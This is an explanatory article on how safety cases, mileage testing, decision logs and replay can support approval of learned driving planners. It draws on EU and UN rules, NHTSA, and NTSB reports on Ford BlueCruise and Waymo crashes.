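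The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Most of the EU AI Act does not apply to cars directly, because Article 2 exempts products covered by certain existing safety laws, including those on vehicle approval. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include automatic logs, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so a pedestrian could not use it to demand an explanation of why a car failed to brake.

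In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asks for comments on the draft global rules, including how they might affect US regulation. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and has suggested a chapter on safety cases, but the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. For now, no federal rule requires a safety case or an explanation of a planner's weights.

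### A safety case for the generator

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be wrong. For a LEADER-type car, it might be: "On mapped city streets, at up to 50 km/h and with up to 20 neighbours, the car causes at most one injury crash per million kilometres." (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer then lists the ways the generator could make the claim false:

| Hazard | Main evidence | Remaining gap |
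|---|---|---|
| A critical road user gets too little weight | Joint mixing with the belief, tests with cut-ins, a separate emergency brake | The belief may be wrong, or the brake may fail for the same reason as the planner |
| The car slows down without need | Counts of needless braking with and without the generator | Simulated drivers behind the car may react better than real ones |
| The scene is unfamiliar | Limits on the inputs, tests unlike the training data, monitoring in service | An unfamiliar combination can stay within every limit |

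Suppose the developer allows underweighted cut-ins to cause a tenth of the crashes, or one per 10 million kilometres. The crash rate from this hazard is a product:

crashes per km = cut-ins per km × share underweighted × chance the planner misses one × chance the emergency brake fails

Say a dangerous cut-in happens every 1,000 kilometres, the planner makes one decision about it, and the emergency brake fails to prevent a crash in 1% of the cases the planner misses. The planner mixes the generator's weights equally with the belief and draws 200 samples. With the faulty generator from the earlier cut-in example, the mixed sampling probability is 0.0055, so the planner misses the cut-in 33% of the time (0.9945^200). The limit of one crash per 10 million kilometres then holds if the generator underweights no more than 3% of dangerous cut-ins:

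0.001 × 0.03 × 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

An engineer can test that requirement with 100 independent, staged cut-ins. If the generator gives enough weight in all of them, there is 95% confidence that it underweights fewer than 3% of cut-ins. Because the hazard has been broken into parts, these tests replace tens of millions of kilometres of driving, and they don't require anyone to explain the generator's weights.

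The saving depends on assumptions that also need evidence. Showing that the emergency brake fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 successful stops, all in cases the planner would have missed. If a bus hides half of the vehicles in those cases from both the planner and the brake, the brake fails at least 50% of the time, and the crash rate rises to one per 200,000 kilometres. The 100 cut-ins must also resemble real ones. An explanation of the generator would help engineers choose tests. If an engineer found that the generator responds to the gap but ignores indicators, the next tests should include vehicles that signal from further away.

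Mixing in the belief gives less protection against needless braking. Suppose a neighbouring vehicle has a 0.001 chance of cutting in, a cut-in costs 100 and slowing costs 0.5. Keeping speed has an expected cost of only 0.1, so the car should not slow. If the generator gives this cut-in almost no weight, the mixed sampling probability is 0.0005. The 200 samples still include a cut-in about 10% of the time, and a single one, with a ratio of 2, raises the estimated cost of keeping speed to 1. The car then slows needlessly, and the driver behind may hit it. A generated weight of 0.1 would almost eliminate the problem, because the planner would draw about ten cut-ins, each with a small ratio. A low weight can therefore make the car too cautious as well as too bold, and a safety filter on top can only add more caution.

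Unfamiliar scenes are the hardest hazard to argue about, because the developer has to estimate how often the car will meet something it has never met. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method, does this by dividing the number of types of encounter seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 25 types appear only once in 50,000 recorded encounters, about one encounter in 2,000 will be of a new type. At ten encounters per kilometre, that is one every 200 kilometres. Most of these will be harmless. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the encounters. PlanT 2.0 drove into a warning sign without cones, and engineers might well file that scene under ordinary roadworks instead of counting it as a new type.

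### Testing by distance

A developer could skip this breakdown and simply drive until the record speaks for itself. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is exp(−r × n). To support a limit on r with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when r is at the limit:

exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

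The last column below assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day:

| Limit to support | Distance without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One needless hard stop per 10,000 km | 30,000 km | Under 4 hours |
| One injury crash per million km | 3 million km | 15 days |
| One fatal crash per 100 million km | 300 million km | About 4 years |

The last limit is a round figure of the same order of magnitude as the average for human drivers in the US. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After a single fatal crash, the developer needs 474 million kilometres in total instead of 300 million.

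Less serious events provide evidence sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission studied 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes for the UN group. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an area of 0.832. A fleet could track such measures from its first day. But the recordings come from human drivers, and a network may crash in ways that people don't. For example, a planner that has missed a crossing cyclist may keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and still hit the cyclist.

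### After an update

A driving record is evidence only for the software version that produced it. If a car has completed 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash and its maker then retrains the generator, the new version's record starts from zero. After 5 million kilometres without a fatal crash, that record supports an upper limit of one fatal crash per 1.7 million kilometres, which is 60 times weaker than the previous version's limit.

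The maker may argue that most of the old evidence still applies because the update changed very little. Engineers could rerun a million recorded decisions through the new version and find that only 500 came out differently. This is useful evidence about ordinary driving, and they should review all 500. However, if the recordings include no fatal crashes, the comparison would not show whether the update made the car worse in the kinds of scenes that cause them.

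An update can affect a LEADER-type planner even if it leaves the generator unchanged. A new prediction network changes the belief that the generator receives, and a faster computer changes how many futures the planner samples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, testing and change control, so that companies wouldn't need a new approval for every model update. This would be practical for companies that update their software often. An audit can confirm that a company follows its process, but the process still has to include tests that could reveal a worse generator.

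Waymo's experience with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm that an update has worked. Its driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district counted five more incidents in November 2025 after a software update meant to fix this, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo said in December that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after Waymo recalled 3,000 vehicles and updated their software again. Federal investigators are examining one from 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

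None of this shows that a learned component was at fault. But overall mileage is weak evidence that a fix for one rare situation works. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, its maker would need about 30,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation, either on the road or in a simulator that reproduces the original fault.

### Replaying one decision

After a crash, an auditor needs to recreate the decision that led to it. For a LEADER-type planner, the log has to hold more than what the cameras saw:

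| Record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The objects, the map and the belief | The generator would respond to a different scene |
| The generator's memory | The same scene could produce different weights |
| The generated weights | Nobody could tell whether the replay matched the original |
| The random seed | The planner could sample different futures |
| The search time and the number of search steps completed | A faster computer could search further and choose another plan |
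| The versions of the networks, planner and other software, and the type of processor | A later fix or a small rounding difference could change the result |

Even with the seed, a planner that runs several searches at once may draw its samples in a different order. Logging the samples avoids this. At ten decisions a second, with 200 samples per decision and 20 one-byte intentions per sample, the samples take up 144 megabytes an hour.

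The auditor first checks that the replay reproduces the logged weights and trajectory. If the log shows a weight of 0.02 and the replay gives 0.31, some input is missing, and any explanation based on the replay would be about a different decision. Once the two match, the auditor can vary only the seed. With a sampling probability of 0.02, a planner that draws 100 samples misses the cut-in in all of them 13% of the time. If the car in the near miss slows with most other seeds, the failure came from an unlucky draw, which the low weight made more likely. If it fails to slow with almost any seed, the samples are probably not the main problem, and the auditor should check the belief and the costs.

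The UN regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, say it is for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, which would make the records easier to read. But a technology-neutral list of data is unlikely to include a generator's memory, so the developer would have to add it.

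### What the logs showed in two Ford crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, published a detailed account of such records in March 2026. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed and killed three people. The cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The investigators faced the same problem of working out a decision from its records, although the report does not describe an attention generator.

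In the Philadelphia crash, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around a stopped Hyundai Elantra. The Ford's BlueCruise module recorded what its combined camera and radar system detected in the last two seconds:

| Time before impact | Recorded vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
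| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |

These records established that the car was in hands-free mode at 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but it needed a confidence of 5. The moving vehicle was probably the one that swerved. The Elantra was about 64 metres ahead at the time, and the system did not register it until 0.4 seconds before the impact.

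The records went back only two seconds, so they did not show when the other car had changed lanes, and the NTSB could not determine how long the Elantra had been in clear view. The car tracked several objects, but the module recorded only the one treated as the lead vehicle. It logged a request for a collision warning just before the impact, but not whether the driver received one. An output of "no vehicle" also does not explain why the system missed a stopped car. The NTSB concluded that high speed, darkness and a stationary vehicle had probably put the situation beyond what the car's collision avoidance systems could handle.

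A driver monitoring system logged, with high confidence, that the driver had been attentive for the last five seconds. A photograph from the same system showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. The log correctly recorded the system's judgement, but the judgement was wrong. A logged weight can mislead in the same way, even when it is accurate.

In the other crash, in San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not find the cause. In both cases, investigators needed Ford's help to learn whether BlueCruise had been on. US rules do not require carmakers to record data about partial automation. A 2024 amendment extends the recording of basic data such as speed from 5 to 20 seconds but does not add such a requirement.

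A two-second log would be especially poor for a generator with memory, because a bus that braked ten seconds earlier might have caused a low weight. Saving the memory at the start of the log would let an auditor reproduce the weight, but the auditor would need a longer log to see how that memory formed.

The NTSB is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, where a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and she had minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), relies on video and gives no cause. Video can show when the child became visible and when the car slowed, but not whether the planner had accounted for a child running out before she appeared. If a LEADER-type planner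 had been driving and its belief did not include such a child, no generated weight could have made it plan for her.

### Should explanations be compulsory?

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to a driving system's safety analysis as well as earn the public's trust. Japan's October proposal raises concerns that the decisions of single-model systems are hard to inspect, hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a root cause after an accident. The best argument for including explanations in the safety analysis is that nobody can drive 300 million kilometres before launch, let alone after every update, so the safety case for a new car has to rest partly on understanding how it works.

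The opposing view is that the public needs cars that crash less, and that regulators should measure crash rates directly. A rule that favoured readable planners could lead to more deaths if those planners drove worse. Suppose a readable planner causes an injury crash every 800,000 kilometres and an opaque one every million. Over a billion kilometres, requiring the readable planner would lead to 250 more injury crashes. A company could also easily meet a general duty to explain by submitting plausible but unfaithful saliency maps or written reasons, and an inspector who relied on them might approve a car that a good test would have rejected.

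The evidence a safety argument can use depends on how rare the failure is. If a vehicle stops needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres, a fleet can collect the evidence in an afternoon, and an explanation of the component adds little to the case for approval. For a fatal crash every 100 million kilometres, collecting performance evidence would take years too long, so the argument has to rely on the parts of the system and how they fail together. That requires evidence about causes, which is narrower than an explanation of the network. In the worked safety case, the developer needed to know how often the generator underweights a vehicle cutting in and whether the emergency brake fails in the same scenes, and could learn both without interpreting the parameters.

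A reasonable rule would therefore require that every serious failure be replayable and that the manufacturer test its explanation of the cause. If a company blames a low weight on a hidden indicator, it should show that uncovering the indicator raises the weight and makes the car slow down, and that its fix works in other scenes with hidden indicators. The UN regulation's requirements for data storage and monitoring could support such a rule if the stored data are sufficient to rerun the decision. A company that could not find the cause would have to restrict where the car drives or add a protection that does not depend on the generator.
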